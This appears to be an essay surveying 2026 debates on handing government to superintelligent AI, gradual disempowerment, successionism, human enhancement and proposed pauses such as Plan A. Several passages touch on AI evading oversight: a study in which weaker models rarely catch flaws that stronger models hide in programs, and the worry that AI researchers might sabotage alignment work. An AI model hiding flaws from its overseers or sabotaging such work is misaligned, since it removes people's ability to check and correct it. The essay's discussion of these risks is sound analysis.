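### The argument for a better provider

In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander defended handing government over to AI. He treats government as a service that people want to keep them safe, settle disputes and spend money well. If an AI could do this better than politicians, it should get the job, just as patients leave operations to surgeons.

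Alexander describes several versions of handover. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), the best-known reply, reports that he seems to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". In this version, once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

Handing control to a superintelligence would take away voters' shared power to remove a government that most of them dislike. An ordinary citizen might seem to give up very little. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated that an American's vote had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone might gladly exchange that chance for better hospitals, but the figure does not measure the much greater power that voters have together.

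Supporters also compare government to driving, arguing that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The comparison works as long as people agree on the goal. Statistics can show which driver has fewer crashes, but much of politics consists of choices that statistics can't settle, such as how many crashes a town should accept for faster traffic.

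Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* makes a related objection to automating American federal agencies, arguing that what a government produces cannot be separated from the debate that leads to it. When residents argue about where to put a new road, some learn how it would harm their neighbours and may change their minds. If an AI announced the best route straight away, residents would avoid the argument but would not have made the decision themselves.

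### Is a kind ruler enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether people could be free under a ruler who never mistreated them. On one view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with what they want to do, so a benevolent superintelligence might leave them freer than any government has. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that power over people can make them unfree even if nobody uses it. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. On Pettit's view, people would lose their freedom as soon as they handed power to the AI, however well it treated them.

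An aligned AI might recognise that people value self-government and let them keep their elections, but they would then govern themselves only with its permission. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) similarly argues that once someone controls a superintelligence, people will have civil liberties only if its controllers allow them.

Teslo fears that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that somebody else directs. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. Jack Despain Zhou is blunter, writing "I do not consent" in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026).

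Zhou argues that no machine could be aligned with humanity as a whole, because humanity has no single will. Even one person has competing wishes. Any permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it. Suppose some farmers want to flood a valley for irrigation and the villagers who live there want to stay. An elected government would also have to disappoint one group, but that group could campaign and perhaps win next time. If people had handed control to an AI, the losers could only hope that it would change its decision.

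This is a strong argument against making any settlement permanent. Zhou is less convincing when he says that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first. That may be true of people, but a benevolent superintelligence would be an exception by definition.

A referendum on handing control to a superintelligence could supply only partial consent, because the majority would also be deciding for everyone who voted no and for people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up all their future freedom. A vote to hand over control permanently has the same defect. If voters could cancel the arrangement every ten years, they would be delegating control rather than giving it up. Even then, a superintelligence could probably persuade them to renew it, so a yes vote might not be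 good evidence of consent.

### The dispute of November 2026

By autumn, people inside the AI companies were arguing about handover in public. In an October lecture at Harvard, later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he added that people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He urged his audience to reject that consensus.

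On 25 November, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

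Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he often supports letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Sam Altman, for instance, had called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea", yet OpenAI, like Anthropic, is trying to automate more and more work, including its own research.

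Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions should go to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover to AI, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

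Mowshowitz, however, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Amodei's record shows how hard it is to apply his distinction, not that he secretly favours handover. Unlike driving a car, which is a task, deciding who deserves what share of an economy is a large part of governing, even if a company sells it as a service.

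There is no good measure of how many people support handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety favour it, with a higher share inside AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote the essay, so the figure is rough.

Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build a technology that replaces people's work, but companies have instead asked how people would like to adjust it. For example, about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided how to use their answers. Lovely also notes that Amodei has said joint oversight by several democracies would be "the work of years", yet thinks AI powerful enough to need it could arrive in 2027.

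### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but every other plan he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last once a superintelligence exists. The one exception is not to build superintelligence at all.

Competition is the main reason to expect instability. Firms that keep human managers or wait for human approval could lose business to firms that let AI act at once. Armies would face the same pressure, since a day's delay could lose a war. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals.

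Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes people can keep control by monitoring AI systems and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

Another possibility is to give everyone a personal AI that protects their interests. Dickens objects that liberal rights protect only those whom a society includes, and that spreading powerful AI widely makes catastrophes caused by competition more likely. If everyone's assistant can provide a design for a deadly virus, one user may be enough to release it.

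Developers could also train a superintelligence to leave final decisions to people. It might explain the options, wait for a decision and accept being switched off. Anthropic says it already trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. However, whoever gave a superintelligence its instructions, whether a person or a government, would have enormous power. It could serve a dictator if it obeyed every order, but to refuse tyrannical orders it would have to judge for itself which ones were tyrannical, and so would make some of the final decisions.

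Human institutions have handled a milder version of this problem. Most democracies have armies that could overthrow the government, yet their generals obey ministers who know less about war. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates but can change the law that gives them this power. These arrangements have lasted for decades, so people can sometimes keep control of experts who know more than they do. But generals obey partly because they depend on soldiers who might refuse to follow them, and a superintelligence would not need soldiers' cooperation. Mowshowitz has shown that the known plans have serious gaps, but not that a stable plan is impossible.

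### How people could lose control without a decision

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower way for people to lose control of their future. States and markets serve people partly because they depend on what people contribute. As AI takes over those contributions, the pressure to serve people weakens. This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone voting to hand over control.

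| What institutions need now | What people get in return | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Wages and schooling | AI agents and robots |
| Taxes on wages | A say in public spending | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Some protection, since they can refuse orders | Automated forces and offices |
| Customers | Products that suit them | Trade between AI-run firms |

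The process might begin when firms replace workers with AI to cut costs. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, so people would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, supply more than 80% of American federal revenue, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies. It would then have good reason to serve those companies' interests and less reason to educate people who would never pay much tax.

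Each change makes the next one easier, even if every AI involved does exactly what its user asks. Rich companies can pay for lobbying and favourable media, and voters who get their news and companionship from AI may come to accept this. Strikes no longer work, because few people have jobs. Citizens might keep the vote but find that every party depends on the same companies.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because oil money makes their governments less dependent on taxpayers. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and found that becoming more dependent on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

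The historical evidence makes gradual disempowerment plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. Even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody. Pensioners can keep a good income after they stop working, but they can also vote, and most have working relatives who expect pensions too.

A benevolent superintelligence might notice the problem and protect people from it. But if it had to overrule companies and governments to do so, people would be relying on it much as they would after a handover.

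Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. They might keep all their current legal powers without knowing how to use them.

### Could enhanced people keep control?

Enhancement might help people understand what the machines were doing and spot misleading arguments that fooled everyone else. Enhanced people could also stay useful as workers for longer, which would slow gradual disempowerment. But despite his hopes for brain implants, Elon Musk still says superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", according to Mills.

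How much people could check depends on the work. At two minutes a page, a mathematician would need more than four working years to read the 250,000-page version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, and someone who read ten times as fast would still need about five months. Checking programs confirmed the formal proof within a day, so for mathematics a good program helps far more than faster reading. But no program can check whether a proposed law is fair, so an enhanced judge could contribute more there.

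The nearest experimental evidence comes from AI systems overseeing one another. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how language models of different abilities performed against each other in four games, then estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At that gap, the stronger side would be expected to win about ten games out of eleven. The estimated success rate for oversight was about 52% in a debate game, but only 10% when the overseer had to catch a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in a program. The estimates fell further as the gap grew.

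These results suggest that enhancement would help by narrowing the gap, though the games tested models rather than enhanced people. But the gap would keep widening if AI kept improving faster than enhanced children could grow up, so even a gain of 100 IQ points might make someone a good supervisor only briefly.

Enhanced supervisors could also become a second elite. Suppose 200 of them audit a superintelligence and report that it is working well. Nobody else can follow their reasoning, so the public has to trust them as well as the machine. If they decided to use it for their own benefit, they might be the only people who could tell. Dickens observes that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. A small group with better brains and control of a superintelligence could have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

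Governments could reduce this danger by making enhancement widely available and by choosing auditors from rival countries and parties. They could also require the auditors to explain every important decision to a jury of ordinary citizens, who could block it if they weren't persuaded. Jury review would slow decisions, so it would face the same competitive pressure as other kinds of human approval. Enhanced people would therefore probably help most before a superintelligence existed, when they could still change its design or argue against building it.

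## Would it be bad if machines replaced humanity?

If machines replaced humanity, no humans would be left, whereas people who only lost control of their future could still be alive to enjoy it. Most people would call replacement a catastrophe, but successionists think it would be acceptable or even good. Their case depends heavily on the machines being conscious, which nobody yet knows how to test. Even if the machines were conscious, people would not necessarily have to disappear.

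### Inevitable, acceptable or good?

The journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humanity died out as a result. They go further than supporters of handover, who expect people to live on under AI rule. Torres notes that both Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström have written about the view.

People who talk about succession may mean that it is inevitable, that it would be acceptable if the machines were good enough, or that it would be good. The first claim is only a prediction, and someone can make it while dreading the outcome.

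Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that either AI or people augmented with AI will inevitably succeed today's humans. He reasoned that no government or organisation can make decisions for the whole of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to be proud of this succession.

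Countries can sometimes act together without a world government, as they did when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although they would be far more tempted to build superintelligence than they were to keep using those chemicals. Sutton's argument also gives people a reason to expect to lose power, but not to die out. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and took control of their forests, but some chimpanzees still live there. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the certainty of death does not stop doctors from trying to delay it.

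Daniel Faggella, who writes about the long-term future of AI, argues for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would need experiences of its own and the ability to keep developing. A machine that killed everyone to make room for more computer chips would not qualify just because it was intelligent. But Faggella's standard leaves open who would judge whether a machine had met it, and what should happen if most people said no.

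Others have welcomed succession more directly. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to work for people for a time before going their own way, while humanity faded out like an aged parent. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), Ginevra Davis writes that "Man evolved to mine the silicon", a line Teslo quotes, and suggests that creating a successor may be humanity's purpose.

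### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Davis borrows her main image, the bootloader, from Elon Musk. A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts. It may remain on the computer afterwards, but it has nothing left to do. In 2014 Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but in 2025 he wrote that they increasingly appeared to be.

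On 5 October 2026 Musk sounded more cheerful, writing on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres collected some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people are building a successor species. Teslo thought Musk seemed to have made peace with the possibility. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a new version of his old warning and noted that he was still concerned about safety.

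The wording is ambiguous. Musk described what would count as success for a bootloader, but not what should happen to people afterwards. He gave a clearer answer on 1 December on *God Coded*, a podcast covered by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026). According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people should not leave the stage. He hoped for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish.

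Musk also thinks humans should remain as a safety backup, even if technology greatly raises their own intelligence, because nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is. This practical reason for keeping people would apply only until the machines proved reliable.

In July, Musk predicted that people would no longer run the world in ten years, according to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026). In October, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance. Huxiu translated that interview too, under the same title, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Musk's statements are consistent with expecting humanity to lose control but wanting it to survive, which is not successionism.

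### Would a world of machines be better?

Shiller starts from the idea that a good life is equally valuable whoever lives it. If so, a world with more and better lives is a better world, even if none of them are human. Machines could far outnumber humans. The Sun gives out about two quadrillion times as much power as all human brains use, so a civilisation that captured much of the Sun's light could run far more minds than the Earth can feed.

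These numbers matter only if the machines have experiences. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) wrote that an AI tool is "dark inside" and cannot feel pain, joy or love. She objects to calling such a system superhuman because it lacks what people value most about being human. AI has become far more capable since then, but even a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might not feel anything.

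Scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness because they disagree about whether consciousness depends on how a system is organised, as David Chalmers thinks, or requires living tissue. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from the leading scientific theories. They found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that met the indicators.

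Asking AI models whether they are conscious is little help, because their answers may reflect outside pressures more than their experiences. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, points out in his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Chatbot personas that spread among users are under the opposite pressure, because people are more likely to protect a persona that claims to have feelings.

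If unconscious machines replaced people, they might fill the galaxy with cities and solve every problem in mathematics, and nobody would enjoy any of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one ever saw either. But someone could agree with Moore without thinking that unseen beauty is worth everyone's life.

A successionist could reply that the possible gain is so large that it outweighs the doubt:

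**expected value of replacement = chance that the machines are conscious × value of their world if they are**

Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the machines would be conscious, but if they were, their world would contain a million times as much good experience as the human world. The expected value of replacement would then be 10,000 times that of keeping things as they are. This assumes that conscious machines would be happy. If they were miserable, their world could be vastly worse than ours.

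The calculation also leaves out the option of having both. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines in space could leave all of that light to people and lose almost nothing. They would also lose little by waiting. If their civilisation could last a billion years, a century spent studying consciousness first would take one ten-millionth of that time. Shiller's argument is strongest if people and machines must compete for one planet. Otherwise, even someone who cares only about the total amount of good experience has little reason to want humanity gone. Torres doubts that posthumans would choose to share, but that would be a reason to fear them.

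### Arguments from evolution and parenthood

Some successionists say that replacement would continue a natural process. Kulveit quotes a manifesto by Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Jezos describes a universe that favours matter which captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and calls on people to help this process. But a process can be natural without being good. Smallpox was very effective at using its surroundings to make copies of itself, and people were right to eradicate it.

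A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* similarly argues that if a formula for value ranks a uniform cloud of gas above everything else, people should distrust the formula. The commenter adds that successionism does not have to maximise anything, since someone might just want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from 2024. Such a preference avoids ranking a gas cloud highest, but it gives other people no reason to share it.

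Davis's idea of humanity's purpose has the same weakness. Early fish were a step towards human beings, but they did not exist to produce us. She also observes that people often prepare the way for others, as the immigrants who came to Ellis Island did. Many of them did make sacrifices for grandchildren they would never meet, but they chose to go, and their plans did not require the death of everyone who stayed behind.

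Moravec, quoted by Kulveit, called intelligent machines "ourselves in more potent form". Sutton compares them to children, whom parents guide and then allow to become "their own beings". These views have some merit, because today's models learned from human writing, and a civilisation of their descendants might carry on parts of human culture.

Children do not usually require their parents' deaths, although parents eventually die and leave the world to them. Even parents who were proud of their grown son would try to stop him if they learned that he planned to kill the neighbours. Comparing machines to children also overlooks other people's children. Kulveit notes that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and a few companies' "mind children" would take those children's place.

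### What would people lose?

People now alive have a claim to go on living, and it is not obvious that any amount of future happiness could override it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and killing the patient to make room for five new people would be even harder to justify. Someone who is killed loses the rest of their life, but a happy machine that is never built does not exist to lose anything. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give beings who might never exist, but few think that creating them can excuse killing people.

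This objection would not apply if everyone agreed. Suppose people freely stopped having children and left the Earth to machines. Nobody would have killed or forced anyone, yet something valuable might still be lost.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with slightly better ones. A museum should not burn a Rembrandt to obtain a slightly better painting. Humanity's songs, languages and family histories may deserve similar protection. The commenter on *Alignment and succession* would be delighted to see an improved forest, and would even replace some poorer forests with it, but not every forest on Earth. This attachment is a reason not to replace humanity, though a large enough improvement might outweigh it.

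The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do depends on expecting others to live after them. A researcher might lose interest in a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop if nobody would be left to need it. Machines could continue other projects, such as mathematics, but the last humans might still find their lives emptier.

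### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

Musk says he fell out with the Google co-founder Larry Page over this question at a birthday party. In his account, he insisted that the future must include people and not just machine consciousness, Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which side Page was on. He says the argument persuaded him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by comparing it to racism. Singer argues that equal suffering deserves equal weight, whatever the species of the sufferer. If machines could suffer, ignoring their pain because they were made of silicon would be a similar mistake. But people could give that pain equal weight without being obliged to die for the machines, just as a nation can resist its own destruction without believing it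 is superior to its neighbours.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denied that humanity's importance can be measured from any cosmic point of view, so people need not apologise for judging from a human one. He imagined far more intelligent and well-meaning aliens arriving with plans for humanity. He thought the natural question for a person who sided with the aliens would be "Which side are you on?", the question Musk put to Page.

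Racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty alone cannot justify everything people do in its name. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not enslave the stranger's child. Similarly, people may refuse to give up their world to conscious machines, but they may not create such machines and mistreat them.

### Why the view attracts people

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads mainly because it relieves discomfort. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may dread becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. Believing that replacing humanity is a noble task would let them stop worrying and carry on working. He expects the pressure to believe this to be strongest among those closest to the technology.

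This could be true of some successionists without making them wrong. One reader commented on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people could explain away fear of AI just as easily, for instance by saying that believers enjoy having a secret and important insight. Kulveit answered that these forms of successionism have almost no support among philosophers. Shiller comes close to being an exception, but this lack of support is still better evidence than Kulveit's untested guess about motives.

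Even people who disagree about the danger of AI usually agree that human extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, although LeCun thinks people can manage the risks and Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. The guests' disagreements about existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. However, guests often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them.

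### The burden of proof

Like replacement by machines, radical enhancement could leave a world without *Homo sapiens*, which is why Torres objects to both. But people who gradually replaced their brains with artificial parts would still be alive, unless the critics of the psychological theory of identity are right. Sutton's augmented humans might survive in the same way.

Successionists cannot use this defence, because the people they want machines to replace would be gone. They must therefore show that the machines would be conscious, that their lives would be good, and that those lives would justify the loss of ours. Someone who is unsure whether uploading preserves a person can take that risk alone, whereas succession would impose it on everybody.

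## Which route should come first?

The order matters even to someone who wants both enhancement and superintelligence, because whichever arrives first will shape the other. Enhanced researchers might work out how to align a superintelligence, or simply build one sooner. If superintelligence comes first, it might perfect enhancement or leave enhanced people with little to do. Proposals range from halting AI for decades to building superintelligence as soon as possible.

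### Would enhanced people align AI or just build it sooner?

Cleverer scientists would probably speed up research of every kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that speeding everything up equally would change only the dates. Suppose that at today's pace superintelligence is 20 years away and a reliable method of alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, superintelligence would arrive in 10 years and the method in 15, which is still too late. But if enhancement made AI research 1.5 times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the method would arrive in 10 years and superintelligence in just over 13.

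Bostrom thought enhancement would probably help AI safety more than AI capabilities. Engineers can improve AI largely by trial and error, but they might not get a second chance after a failure with a superintelligence. Alignment therefore depends more on foresight, and he expected smarter people to have more of it. He also doubted that superintelligence would be more dangerous simply because it arrived earlier. He compared the transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk. The risk depends mostly on how well people manage the transition, unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, which grows the longer humanity waits.

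In a reply to readers of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI down, one co-author was less hopeful. Many highly intelligent people at Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence, the co-author noted, and enhanced children might grow up to race faster. The co-author also suggested that early brain implants might drive their users slightly insane, and that a million of those users might try to build superintelligence in their basements.

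A reader answered that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence. The reader expected most enhanced people to want to stop the few who raced to build it. The staff of AI companies are weak evidence either way, because those companies hire people who want to build AI, but they do show that high intelligence doesn't stop someone from taking part.

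### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI research while scientists enhance people. They don't expect enhanced people ever to match a superintelligence, but think such people might find a way out of the danger. Like critics of brain emulation, they also fear that AI developers might exploit half-finished discoveries about the brain, so they warn that enhancement research could backfire without a halt.

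Benson-Tilsen thinks aligning a superintelligence will require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. He therefore wants many people seven standard deviations above average, far beyond what embryo selection offers today.

The plan depends on timing:

**minimum pause = years until enhanced researchers start work − years until superintelligence**

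If enhanced researchers need 25 years to be born, grow up and train, and superintelligence is five years away, the pause must last at least 20 years. Five years is not an extreme forecast. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. A 20-year pause would end just as the enhanced researchers finished training, so if they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the pause would have to last 30.

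Other assumptions change the sum a great deal:

| Who the researchers are | Years until they start work | Pause if superintelligence is 5 years away | If 15 years away | If 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced adults, after 5 years of development and 10 of training | 15 | 10 | None | None |
| Enhanced children, if the method worked today | 25 | 20 | 10 | None |
| Enhanced children, after 20 more years of development | 45 | 40 | 30 | 15 |

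The ten years of training come from a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey, who pointed out that an adult who became much cleverer would still have to master a new field. Five years to develop the method is generous. kman, a pseudonymous researcher who co-wrote a proposal for editing adults' genes, told readers of *AI 2040* that the proposal now looks "very overly optimistic" and would need big breakthroughs. He thinks methods that work on eggs, sperm or embryos are quite likely to succeed within a couple of decades, which would put the plan in the bottom row.

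Even some people who like the idea of enhancement doubt that there is time for it. One commenter on the survey studied enhancement for years, then switched to alignment after concluding that AI would arrive before a single enhanced generation could grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks there probably is time. He adds that delaying AI helps only if people have a way out to work on in the meantime, and he proposes enhancement as that way out.

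### Could a ban last for decades?

A halt would have to cover the whole world, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, as a speaker argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* It would also have to survive many changes of government. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting would be 60% for 10 years, 36% for 20 and 13% for 40.

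Arms control treaties have both succeeded and failed. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But a treaty can last without everyone obeying it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

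Controlling data centres would not be enough, so governments would also have to slow research. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI by two thirds every year, after 20 years it would need about 3.5 billion times less, and a university or a small company could build it. The improvement would probably hit some limit first, but inspectors could not watch every computer in the world. If research ran at a tenth of its present pace, the computing power needed would fall only ninefold over the same 20 years.

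The AI Futures Project calls a halt of this kind Plan S, an alternative to its main plan. Under Plan S, every major nation bans AI research, which becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows at least tenfold. At that rate, five years of progress would take 50, long enough for an enhanced generation to grow up and work for 25 years. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough, because the line between legitimate computing research and banned AI research is fuzzy, whereas biologists can recognise a cloning experiment fairly easily. The reviewer expects a tenfold slowdown to require massive and intrusive surveillance, partly carried out by AI.

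One reader of the plan suggested destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the chip factories and their machines. If the treaty then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could negotiate again in that time. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a country which had hidden 100,000 processors would have a much greater advantage in a world with few other processors. Another reader, commenting on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum, warned that because Plan S lets chip factories keep growing slowly, AI would advance much faster once the pause ended.

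Destroying chip factories would be enormously expensive, but it would address the worst weakness of a long pause. A ban that only slows technology might leave people with more chips and better methods when it fails than they had when it began.

### Slowing AI until about 2040

The project's main proposal, Plan A, came out in July 2026. It is a recommendation and not a prediction, as the AI Futures Project stresses, and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how it would work:

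1. The United States and China locate existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Inspectors at the factories make sure that new chips go to such centres too.
2. The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together in steps.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI as capable as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
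4. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy, and superintelligence follows.

AI companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their research except the trained models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that outsiders could then check the companies' work.

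Plan A and the halt-and-enhance plan would both buy time to solve alignment, but the first relies on AI researchers and the second on enhanced people. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for unaided people. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few years. They also wouldn't need years to grow up. But people would have to make sure the AI systems were not sabotaging the work, whereas enhanced people would at least start with human values. Neither plan includes evidence that its researchers would be clever enough.

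When readers asked why Plan S does not include enhancement, one author replied that it was only one of several ways to prepare for superintelligence, alongside better public debate and reliable lie detectors. The author thought that raising everyone's IQ by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly, and was reluctant to dwell on a subject that would "raise a lot of hackles". Asked about brain implants, one of the team said that believing in very large gains from them would probably have led to a different scenario.

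Readers replied that AI as good as the best human biologists might solve the remaining problems of enhancement during the pause. This is plausible, but the solutions would come too late to help with Plan A. A child conceived in 2035 with the help of such AI would be about four years old when people handed over control in 2040.

### Objections to Plan A

Hidden chips would also limit how long the plan's pause could remain safe. Alexander reports that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. By the project's calculation, a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. After that, honest countries could no longer feel safe. Kokotajlo says the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but every extra year would make the hidden chips more dangerous.

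The AI researcher Tom Davidson raises a problem he calls "dry tinder". Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres but may not use them for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, developers would have far more computing power than at the start, and an intelligence explosion could be much faster than without a deal. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests studying a version that limits the chips instead. The project's present answer is that each side would destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. The sympathetic reviewer adds that researchers would know more about alignment by then, which might matter more than the speed. Both answers help, but destroying the data centres relies on rival nuclear powers bombing each other's property without starting a larger war.

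Other readers doubt that Chinese leaders would sign. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people richer, but might weaken the Communist Party's control over them. A reader replied that losing the race to the United States would be worse for those leaders, and China is behind. American leaders, by contrast, would be giving up a lead by signing.

Even if everything went as planned, people would lose much of their influence. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a public dividend. Governments would then have one less reason to serve their citizens. Voters would also have little time to understand the decision to hand over control, which comes only two years after alignment becomes a science in 2038.

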